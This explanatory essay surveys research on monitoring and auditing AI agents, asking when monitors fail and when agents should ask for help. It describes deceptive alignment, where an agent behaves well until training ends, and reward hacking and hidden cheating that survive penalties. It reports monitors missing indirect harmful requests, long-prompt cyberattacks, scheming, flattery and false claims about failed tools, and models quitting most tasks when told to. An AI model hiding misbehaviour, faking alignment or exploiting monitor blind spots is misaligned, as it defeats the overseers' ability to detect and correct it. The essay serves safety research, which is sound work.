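Many alignment researchers would avoid training against monitors, or at least against those that read an agent's reasoning or activations. An agent can avoid a penalty by hiding bad behaviour as well as by behaving well. Experiments with language models have shown that penalizing visible signs of cheating can remove the signs while leaving much of the cheating. Designers also can no longer treat a monitor's verdicts as independent evidence once they have trained against them. Critics also worry that developers will use such penalties to fix everyday product faults, and that the monitor will then fail to detect something serious.

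Supporters reply that developers already train against imperfect monitors. The people and models that rate an assistant's answers see only whether they look good, yet training on their ratings seems to have made assistants more helpful and less harmful. On this view, developers have to decide which monitors to train against and which to keep for testing. If they train against several strong monitors that make different mistakes, an agent may learn to behave well more easily than it learns to fool them all. In some experiments with realistic coding tasks, training against monitors does not seem to have produced well-hidden misbehaviour, which is some evidence for this.

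Developers can also respond to a flag without penalizing the agent. If a coding agent cheats on a test, they can fix the test so that cheating no longer earns a reward. They can leave the flagged runs out of the training data, or have a model describe the fault in general terms and train the agent on examples of reasoning about how to avoid it. These responses put less direct pressure on the agent to hide that fault, but it is uncertain whether they work on more capable agents.

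Both sides think it is useful to keep a monitor out of training, but they disagree about how necessary it is. In the invented population, a second monitor that caught half of the 10 hidden proxies would lower their share among the remaining agents from about 1.1% to 0.55%. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and it is hard to measure how much their mistakes overlap. One proposal is to train models with planted faults, such as those in *AuditBench*, against a single detection method. Researchers could then measure how much of the bad behaviour disappears and how much worse the other methods become at detecting what remains.

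### Rewinding training after a failed audit

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to act on audit results without using them as a reward. Developers would audit a model at several points during fine-tuning, the later training that shapes its behaviour, using many methods in parallel, including interpretability tools and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

If an audit found a warning sign, developers would look for its cause in the training logs, the data and earlier versions of the model. They would then rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change the apparent cause, and try again. The change might be as simple as redesigning one reward or removing some badly labelled data. They would keep monitoring the model after release and could put it through the same process again. As a modest example, Anthropic reports that it found reward hacking on coding tasks when it tested partly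 trained versions of its model Claude 3.7, and reduced it by adjusting the fine-tuning.

In this scheme, the audit's result affects the model only through what people conclude about the cause. That should put much less pressure on the model to evade the audit than penalizing every flag would. But repeating the process still selects for models that pass. Anthropic acknowledges that if a model passes only after many failed attempts, developers should worry that they have selected one that evades the audits.

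The two invented populations show why many failures are a bad sign. If 90% of attempts produce the intended drive, 9% a detectable proxy and 1% a hidden one, about nine in ten attempts pass. If only 1% produce the intended drive, 98% a detectable proxy and 1% a hidden one, developers need about 50 attempts on average to get a pass, and the model that passes has a 50% chance of having a hidden proxy. A long run of failures suggests that developers are in a situation like the second, even if the audits are no worse. If they also adjust the training after each failure in ways that happen to help models pass the audits, a hidden proxy is even more likely.

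How many attempts are safe depends on the number and variety of the audits. Anthropic thinks it plausible that with excellent versions of all its proposed methods, developers could make thousands of attempts without doing much harm to the audits. With only two or three methods and some bad luck, a handful might be too many. Both estimates are judgements. Anthropic suggests testing the audits by having researchers who know all of them try to build a misaligned model that passes. Success would expose a weakness, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

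The essay is about systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. According to the essay, the approach will probably become less reliable with systems that reason about AI safety much better than people do, because they might find ways around the audits that no human tester had thought of.

### An agent that waits for training to end

An agent that understands how it is being trained might deliberately work around correction. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The agent's own objective differs from the one used in training, but it temporarily pursues the training objective because it expects this to protect its own.

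In their example, the agent starts at the bottom left of a grid of nine squares. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, but the agent wants to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as it can. There are five episodes, and the designers can modify the agent only after the first and second. If it goes to B in either one, they change its objective to reaching A. The agent knows all this.

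| Plan | Episodes 1 and 2 | Episodes 3 to 5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B straight away | B, then A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

Waiting serves the agent's own objective better. The agent behaves perfectly in training, so the designers see nothing to correct. The advantage of waiting grows with the time the agent expects to spend in use. If there were only one episode after training, both plans would reach B once.

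Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen. The agent's objective has to extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The agent has to understand that training is selecting it for some objective and have some idea what that objective is. It also has to expect the threat of modification to end. An agent that cared only about the current episode would go to B at once, and the designers would correct it. Hacker-Opus was closer to this kind of agent, since it seemed to seek reward only on the current episode.

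Once an agent is fully deceptive, more training may barely change its objective, because the objective hardly affects what the agent does in training. If the agent gives itself away once, correcting it could even make matters worse, by improving its planning so that it makes no more detectable mistakes while leaving its objective unchanged. But a deceptive agent has to do extra work to figure out what training rewards and watch for a chance to pursue its own objective. Training that favours quick decisions might therefore favour an agent that has the intended objective, although nobody knows how large this effect would be.

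In the grid thought experiment, the agent has its objective and knowledge of its training from the start. The agent in Langlois and Everitt's test, which was trained with evolution strategies, had neither. It behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality because policies that did so earned the most reward. A gate can therefore select for behaviour that looks deceptive even when the agent doesn't understand the gate.

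## Does the monitor still work in situations unlike its training data?

An agent can get past a monitor without having learned to evade it. When a new situation makes a proxy drive lead to bad behaviour, the monitor may misjudge the situation too, because designers usually build both the agent and the monitor before that situation arises, from similar data and with similar situations in mind.

### How one shift can affect both

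The most direct reason a monitor fails in the same situations as the agent is that they share training data. If engineers train a judge on recordings of a cleaning robot in its training rooms, and none of those rooms had a plant, neither the robot nor the judge had a chance to learn that soil should stay in its pot. The critic in CoinRun likewise learned a proxy from the same levels as the actor.

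An agent and a monitor can also share concepts. If the robot's network represents soil and dust the same way, a monitor that reads its activations can't tell them apart. Two language models that learned from much of the same text may group the same things together, even if different companies trained them.

A written rule has no training data, but the people who wrote it had familiar cases in mind. The rule that permits suction only at floor level protects a potted plant. If the plant grows in a bed set into the floor, the rule allows suction there and the robot sucks up the soil.

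A monitor that predicts consequences needs a model of the environment, and that model can become wrong when the environment changes. For example, the hot-water tank's shield would have a wrong model if a pipe burst.

A shift from the training data doesn't have to affect both the agent and the monitor. The first potted plant a robot encounters is unfamiliar to the robot, but the monitor's rule about nozzle height works as well there as anywhere else.

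### A shift in numbers

In this invented example, an agent in familiar situations fails once in every 1,000 actions, and the monitor misses 5% of those failures. In unfamiliar situations, the agent fails once in every 10 actions, and the monitor misses 60% of the failures.

Undetected failures in familiar situations: 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

Undetected failures after the shift: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6 in 100

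The shift makes undetected failures 1,200 times as common. If the monitor's miss rate had been independent of the shift, it would have stayed at 5%:

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

That would have been 100 times as many as before. The remaining factor of 12 comes from the monitor getting worse at the same time as the agent.

Engineers who measure only averages can underestimate how many failures the monitor misses. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions take place in shifted situations, where its failure rate is 10% instead of 0.1% and the monitor's miss rate is 60% instead of 5%. The agent's average failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199. If the engineers plant test failures evenly across the agent's actions, they find an average miss rate of 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0555. Multiplying these averages gives a prediction of about 1.1 undetected failures in 10,000 actions,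 but the true figure is about 6.5. More than 90% of those failures occur in the 1% of actions in shifted situations.

### Softer wording gets past the model and the monitor

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured a real model and its monitors under the same shift in how openly people word harmful requests. Karne prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 requests, each with the same aim, and gave each version to the language model Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, but 340 of the indirect ones.

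The monitors included four guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Karne set each one to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. One of them, Qwen3Guard, flagged 99% of the blunt requests but only 40% of the indirect ones.

A missed request does harm only if the model answers it. Of the requests that the model answered, Qwen3Guard missed 3 of the 12 blunt ones (25%) and about 250 of the 340 indirect ones (about 74%). With only 12 blunt requests, this comparison is rough. Two other guards also did worse on answered requests when the wording was indirect, but the fourth, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 55% of the indirect ones and 42% of the blunt ones.

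Karne's explanation is that the model and the guards both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard by calculating how its activations typically change from an indirect request to a blunt one, then adding that change while the guard processed indirect requests. The text stayed the same, but the share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A similar change calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%.

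The experiment altered only one guard, and answering a harmful request differs from pursuing a proxy drive. But the result shows that a shared concept can make a model and its monitor fail on the same cases, even though nobody designed the wording to fool the monitor.

### Failures left out of a monitor's training

Testing how a monitor handles a new kind of failure requires failures that its training data doesn't contain. Existing guard models have been trained on vast collections of known failures, so researchers would have to discover several new kinds, and developers would soon train the next models on those too. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, instead trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven known kinds of failure. The underlying language models'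 original training text may have included such behaviour, but the researchers argue that guard models learn which behaviour is bad mostly from later training.

They then added two detectors of unusual inputs. The first is a language model trained on safe conversations, and its score is high when it assigns low probability to the words of a new conversation. The second measures how far the guard's activations for a new conversation are from its usual activations for safe training conversations. The monitor adds a weighted detector score to the guard's score and flags the conversation if the total is above a threshold. The researchers set the weight without using any of the unfamiliar failures.

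The table shows the share of bad conversations that each monitor caught when it flagged 1% of familiar safe ones. The guards are based on Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion parameters.

| Type of failure | Guard alone | With activation detector | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful answers | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Answers to disguised harmful requests | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
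| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming in written reasoning | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that combining the two detectors raised average detection from 38.8% to 45.7%, but these averages include the familiar harmful answers in the first row. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the monitor still misses about six in ten.

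In one of the conversations about failed tools, a user asked for a gym playlist. The tool returned an error, but the assistant said it had created the playlist. In the guard's training data, tool calls had always succeeded and counted as safe, so the guard seems to have learned that tool calls in general are safe. The word-prediction detector helped little because it averages its score over every word in a conversation, and only a few words in a conversation like this are unusual.

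Even so, detecting unusual inputs can be a better use of computing power than building a larger guard. In another model family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 36.7%, while a 32-billion-parameter guard without detectors averaged 36.0%.

### Long prompts and long conversations

A harmful request can also be familiar in kind but unfamiliar in format. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns, but not on long prompts. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories and could run to about a million tokens (words or parts of words).

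| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Many-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
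| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above 0. With 100 harmless tokens around the attack, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the average is about −0.999 and the probe misses the attack. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

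The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. In the invented example, the highest average would be 5 regardless of the prompt's length. But a longer prompt also has more harmless stretches that might score highly by chance. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

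Attacks spread over many turns were hard to detect for a different reason. They begin innocently and gradually become malicious. Every probe in the table missed at least a quarter of these attacks, even though the probes were trained on conversations of this kind. The rolling-window probe did even worse on attacks disguised as part of a story, missing 42% of them.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) also found that some monitors, but not all, fail as agent sessions grow from 2 turns to 64. When the monitors had the information they needed to judge the sessions, their average performance declined smoothly with length, but this average didn't describe any individual monitor. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores didn't predict this. Engineers therefore have to test each monitor at the session lengths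 it will encounter in use.

### Training the monitor on more kinds of failure

Adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling windows gave a similar improvement without any long training prompts. The engineers could use either remedy only because they knew that long prompts were a problem.

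Training on a variety of known failures might also prepare a monitor for unknown ones. To test this, Feng and colleagues added six of their seven unfamiliar kinds of failure to a guard's training data and tested it on the seventh. Detection rose from 37% to 82% when the seventh kind was scheming, but reached only 2% when it was insecure code.

Some of the improvement could have come from one added kind that resembled the test. The researchers therefore also trained six separate guards, each with one added kind, and counted a failure as detected if any of the six flagged it. Together, these guards caught 58% of the scheming, so variety seems to have helped there. But they caught 69% of the answers to disguised requests, compared with 61% for the single guard trained on all six kinds. The comparison somewhat favours the separate guards, because their false alarms add up too.

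More training data can also make a monitor flag harmless requests. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings. Its detection rate on new indirect requests that the model would answer rose from 24% to 98%, but it began to flag 16% of harmless indirect requests because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings, this false-alarm rate fell to 1.1% and Qwen3Guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

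Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained a monitor to recognize users seeking help with cyberattacks and then had it look for dangerous actions by AI agents. This gave 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts would have given. But when they asked the trained monitor whether the user in a conversation about cyberattacks was French, it tended to answer yes if the conversation was harmful. It had learned a proxy of its own, answering the question from training instead of the one in the prompt. Further training on following instructions largely corrected this.

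### Combining monitors that differ

A monitor that differs from the agent may still work when the agent fails, but only if the difference leads it to make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues tried a group of five guards trained on the same data, hoping they would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The guards' scores were highly correlated, and the group caught slightly fewer failures than a single guard.

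Karne combined monitors of different types, including guards that read the text and probes that read the model's activations. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Karne also tested pairs that flagged a request whenever either monitor did. With each pair limited to 1% false alarms in total, none was better than the best single monitor. Three of the four guards also caught more of the indirect requests that the model answered than the probes did, probably because the probes relied on the same internal assessment of harm that had led the model to answer.

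Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training text is one possible explanation. But correlating errors can exaggerate how alike the models are, because it compares their forecasts on each question with the same outcome. For example, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

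Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors reading the same evidence tend to fail together, and that using separate sources and a rule engine reduces this. For the cleaning robot, a scale under the dust bag would register 200 grams of soil even if two learned judges watching the same video both mistook it for dust. But the scale would register the soil only after the robot had taken it, and it couldn't detect a sweeper that scattered dust.

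Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with a language model that reads the prompt only when the probe's score is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. With Gemini 2.5 Flash reading about 8% of prompts, the pair had a lower estimated error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty was large. This arrangement doesn't help when the probe's score is clear but wrong. The linear probe may score a long attack so low that the language model never receives the prompt.

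### Stopping because a situation is unfamiliar

A gate can also stop the agent in unfamiliar situations, even without evidence that the agent is misbehaving. This needs no list of possible failures, but it can stop a lot of harmless activity. Feng and colleagues tested this approach on harmless conversations translated into Swahili, a language their training data didn't contain. The guard flagged none of them on its own, but 98.4% when combined with the activation detector.

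Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%, without lowering average detection of the failures in the benchmark. Developers can therefore remove some kinds of false alarm by adding a few examples, once someone has confirmed that the conversations are harmless. But after that, the gate has to rely on the guard to recognize harmful Swahili conversations, and the benchmark doesn't include any.

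How unusual a situation looks also poorly predicts whether the agent's drive will cause trouble. New wallpaper might set off the cleaning robot's detector, while a CoinRun level with the coin moved might look too ordinary to trigger a detector.

A monitor's own uncertainty is another possible warning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, studied language models that produce a whole text at once and refine it over many steps. They ran a simple probe at every step and counted how often its score came close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The probe's verdict was less accurate when this happened more often, so they sent cases with many borderline scores to a stronger probe. This helps with borderline cases, but a probe can also be consistently wrong about an unfamiliar case without its score ever coming close to the boundary.

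The earlier invented example shows the possible downside of stopping actions. Of 10,000 actions, 100 take place after the shift. Suppose a detector stops 80% of these and 1% of the familiar ones, whether they are good or bad.

Stops after the shift: 100 × 0.8 = 80

Stops in familiar situations: 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

Undetected failures fall from about 6.5 to 1.7, so 179 stops prevent about five of them. After the shift, 1.2 in 100 actions are still undetected failures, 240 times the rate in familiar situations. If every stop means a question to the owner, 179 questions are probably too many to save five potted plants, but they could be well worth asking if each failure would send a large payment to the wrong account.

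## Can the agent notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help?

An external detector measures only how unusual a situation looks. The agent may have better information about whether it knows what to do. If it is unsure, it could hand control to an expert, such as its owner or a more capable system, and take over again once it is sure. The designers then wouldn't need to know which proxy drive the agent has, as long as it becomes unsure in the situations where that drive leads to bad behaviour.

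Predicting the drive takes much more work. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to use an agent's training to predict what it will pursue in unfamiliar environments. The researchers trained agents with over 100 pipelines and tested them in more than 250 such environments.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent that had learned to run right, past the coin, ask an expert for help. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move. They tested each method on 1,000 levels.

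At each step, the agent's network gives every possible move a probability. The researchers tried five signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the most likely move or probabilities spread over many moves. They used the training levels to set thresholds for asking and didn't limit the number of requests. For example, an agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability fell into the lowest 20% of those it had produced in training. The researchers then compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

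With any of the five signs, the agent reached the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help. But it made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it reached the coin. The agent can still turn back in CoinRun, but asking for help after a mistake would be too late if the mistake were permanent.

The researchers next used an anomaly detector that had learned what normal training levels look like. It did slightly better than the five signs when given the screen, and clearly better when given the agent's internal features. But asking for help at random worked better than any of the five signs and about as well as the detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work well because many come early in a level, before the agent has made a mistake.

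To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies to decide when to ask for help. They trained them directly on the test levels, which designers normally couldn't do. Both policies did far better than random asking, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy given the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, so no method that relies on them can respond to a coin in the wrong place.

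### Why an agent can be confident and wrong

Move probabilities measure how sure an agent is about its next move, not about its goal. Suppose the agent asks for help whenever its highest probability is below 0.6. As it passes a coin, it might give running right a probability of 0.97, because running right always led to reward in training, so it doesn't ask for help. It asks only when it reaches the wall, where it can't run any further and might give each of four moves a probability of 0.25.

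Training does little to make the agent uncertain earlier. An agent that had only seen coins at the wall could earn every reward by going to the wall, without learning what a coin looks like.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was best in more than 3 environments, and random asking again did surprisingly well. In 15 environments, policies for asking for help worked better when they could see the agent's surroundings than when they relied only on its internal features. The researchers suggest that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't learn easily usable information about its own uncertainty. Their CoinRun levels differed in difficulty, though, so an agent might need help there because it lacked skill rather than because it had the wrong goal.

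### Telling language models to quit

A language model can consider in words whether it knows enough to continue. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 tasks involving simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. The users' instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but it isn't clear which Alice Smith the user means.

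Merely telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40. The table compares models given this stronger instruction with the same models given no option to quit:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
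| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet lost almost no helpfulness despite quitting most tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues think this suggests that the models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. But another language model assigned the scores, and the simulator was designed to make failures more likely, so quitting was probably right more often than it would be in ordinary work. The tasks also tested whether a model notices missing information, whereas a model with a proxy drive might have all the information it needs and see nothing risky in its plan.

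### Keeping several models of the expert

The CoinRun agent had learned one way of playing. If it had also kept "go to the coin" as a possible explanation of what the designers wanted, the two explanations would have disagreed at the first misplaced coin. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with proofs. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, for example a person doing the task. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that represents how plausible it is, and then works as follows:

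1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
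4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the cleaning robot is beside a plant and has kept two models of its owner:

| Action | Owner wants clean floors | Owner wants dust collected | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the floor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Empty the pot | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.1, so the robot vacuums the floor with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.9. It never empties the pot on its own, and nobody had to foresee that a drive to collect dust would lead it to the plant pot. In a room without a plant, both models might give 0.9 to vacuuming and 0.1 to waiting, and the robot would not need to ask.

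### Why requests become rare

The learner asks when its models disagree, and the demonstrator's answer then lowers the weight of the models that predicted it badly. Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step, A for the number of possible actions and w for the true model's starting weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ (A/α³) × (24/w + 12)

Because the total is finite, θ can't keep returning to 0.1, or to any other fixed level, forever. The learner may still ask infinitely often, but at longer and longer intervals. For example, if θ shrank as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the learner would ask about 10% of the time after 100 steps and 1% after 10,000.

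The probability that the learner always keeps the true model is at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, it is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own, because it gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.

The main theorem limits how likely a bad event becomes when the learner replaces the demonstrator. Let p be the probability that the event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator did everything, and let s be the right-hand side of the bound on requests. With x = t²s/(27p), the probability that the event happens and the learner has always kept the true model is at most:

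t²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³

This limit approaches zero as p does, so an event that the demonstrator would almost never cause remains unlikely under the learner. The theorem assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it.

The guarantee is extremely weak numerically. With w = 0.001, α = 0.00001 and three actions, the learner has at least a 99% chance of always keeping the true model, but s is about 7 × 10¹⁹. Even for a single step, the limit on bad events falls below 1 only if p is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000.

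The algorithm did much better in a small simulation. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who left if their recommendations clearly didn't follow the pattern they wanted. The learner started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation in only about 12,300 steps per run, so the learner asked for help with around 4% of recommendations. However, its initial models included the true demonstrator, and they all had the same simple form.

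### Models that wait for an opportunity

The post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents asking for help when models disagree as protection against a model with an objective of its own. Such a model could predict the demonstrator perfectly until it had a chance to cause harm. But to cause harm, it has to recommend something that the true model wouldn't, and this disagreement makes the learner ask for help.

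A commenter objected that the learner could have to ask a huge number of questions. Suppose there are N models and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, the bad models all recommend a catastrophe. On each of the others, a single bad model disagrees with the rest. Every decision then looks the same to the learner, so it has to ask N times. The commenter thought the true model of a human might start with a weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make N impossibly large.

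One author replied that ordinary observations would quickly rule out most of the wrong models, because they would fail to predict even something as simple as the next paragraph of text. After that, the true model's weight relative to the treacherous ones is what matters. Another commenter sketched a method for models that make definite predictions. If the treacherous models have a total weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ, the method needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is about 17, ignoring constant factors. The first commenter accepted the sketch but thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

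The same ratio also affects how much computation the learner needs. An efficient system would probably run one model most of the time, while this learner has to run every model it considers plausible. Cohen and colleagues can make the algorithm computable by limiting the list to fast programs, but it would still need too much computation to be practical.

The list has to include the true demonstrator, which they consider a weakness because any computer model of a person will differ from the real one. If all the models on the list are wrong in the same way, they won't disagree, so the learner won't ask for help. Designers also have to choose α well below w without knowing w.

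An approximation that takes less compute is to train a few predictors and have the agent ask for help when they disagree. The driving agent in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with several predictors of how well each action will turn out, all of which get their input from the same part of the network. If that part left out an object, as the CoinRun agent's features left out the coin, every predictor would have no information about it, and they could agree on the wrong action.

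Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, suggest another use for a cautious learner that asks for help. Developers often penalize a reinforcement-learning agent for departing from a model that imitates trusted behaviour. An ordinary imitator may give some probability to an action the trusted person would never take, because it has seen too little data to rule the action out. The cautious learner gives such actions less probability, so an agent penalized for departing from it has less room to exploit the imitator's ignorance. The researchers acknowledge that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

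### Judging by similar situations

An agent can't learn safely without help if a mistake may be permanent. An untried action could lead to lasting success or to disaster, and an agent on its own can't find out which without trying it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, even an agent with a mentor must either keep asking at a high rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

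This is true even though they assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using the mentor's action from one situation in another at distance d lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L. But if the mentor's way of acting is also simple enough to learn, the agent can act alone near situations it has asked about and ask again when it gets far from them, and both the rate of asking and the added risk of catastrophe approach zero over time.

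The agent has to know in advance what kinds of policy the mentor might be following, and it needs a suitable measure of the distance between situations. If the agent's features omit the coin, a level with a coin in the middle can be at distance zero from a level without one, even though the two require different moves. The assumption about similar situations then fails, and the agent has no signal that it should ask for help.

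*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that have to earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, but may do so very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is about 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.53 for n = 10.

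### When the agent's concepts stop fitting

A list of models may not cover the case that Byrnes raised, in which an agent learns so much that its goal no longer has a clear meaning. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when this happens, but much less sure what should happen next.

The agent could reject any plan that triggers the monitor. This is fairly safe, but an agent that finds every plan doubtful does nothing, and its developers would probably make it less cautious until it became useful. Alternatively, the monitor could shut down the agent and show its internal activity to programmers, who would decide how good the plan was. Byrnes doubts that people could understand the activity or keep up with the cases.

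The third possibility is an agent that wants to ask for clarification. It could use all its intelligence to explain the problem and to learn when its owner would like it to ask. But its wish to ask is also learned and may generalize badly. Byrnes wonders what such an agent would do if its supervisor were drunk or dead, and whether it would ask leading questions. The dust collector might ask, "Shall I remove the loose dirt from this pot?", and an owner who wasn't looking could easily agree.

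Cohen and colleagues built asking for help into their learner's algorithm, so the learner doesn't have to want to ask. When it asks, the demonstrator looks at the situation and acts. The learner never words a question, which protects against leading questions, but this works only for tasks that the demonstrator can do personally. Byrnes's agent could ask about a plan that no human could have produced, but its owner would then have to rely on the agent's explanation.

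Paul Christiano has argued that a roughly helpful agent would want to correct its own remaining faults, including faults in how it asks for help. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he thinks the agent's idea of what it means for someone to want something could drift without the agent noticing anything to correct.

### What help costs and when it fails

Danesh and colleagues account for the expert's time by subtracting a fraction of the expert's average reward per step from the score for each step the expert is in control. Suppose an expert earns 10 points over 200 steps, or 0.05 per step, and the fraction is 0.4. Each step of help then lowers the score by 0.02 points, so 50 steps lower it by one point. The researchers acknowledge that the real burden of expert help varies with the situation, and that their simulated experts don't reproduce the variability and biases of human ones.

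Frequent interruptions are also a problem. The CoinRun agent handed over control one step at a time, which would exhaust a person. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator by Hoque and colleagues that starts asking for help when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts less often.

Robots could also decide before starting a task whether to ask for help. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), the robot bases this decision on its first view of the scene. An early request gives the supervisor time to respond, but the first view can't reveal a problem that appears halfway through the task.

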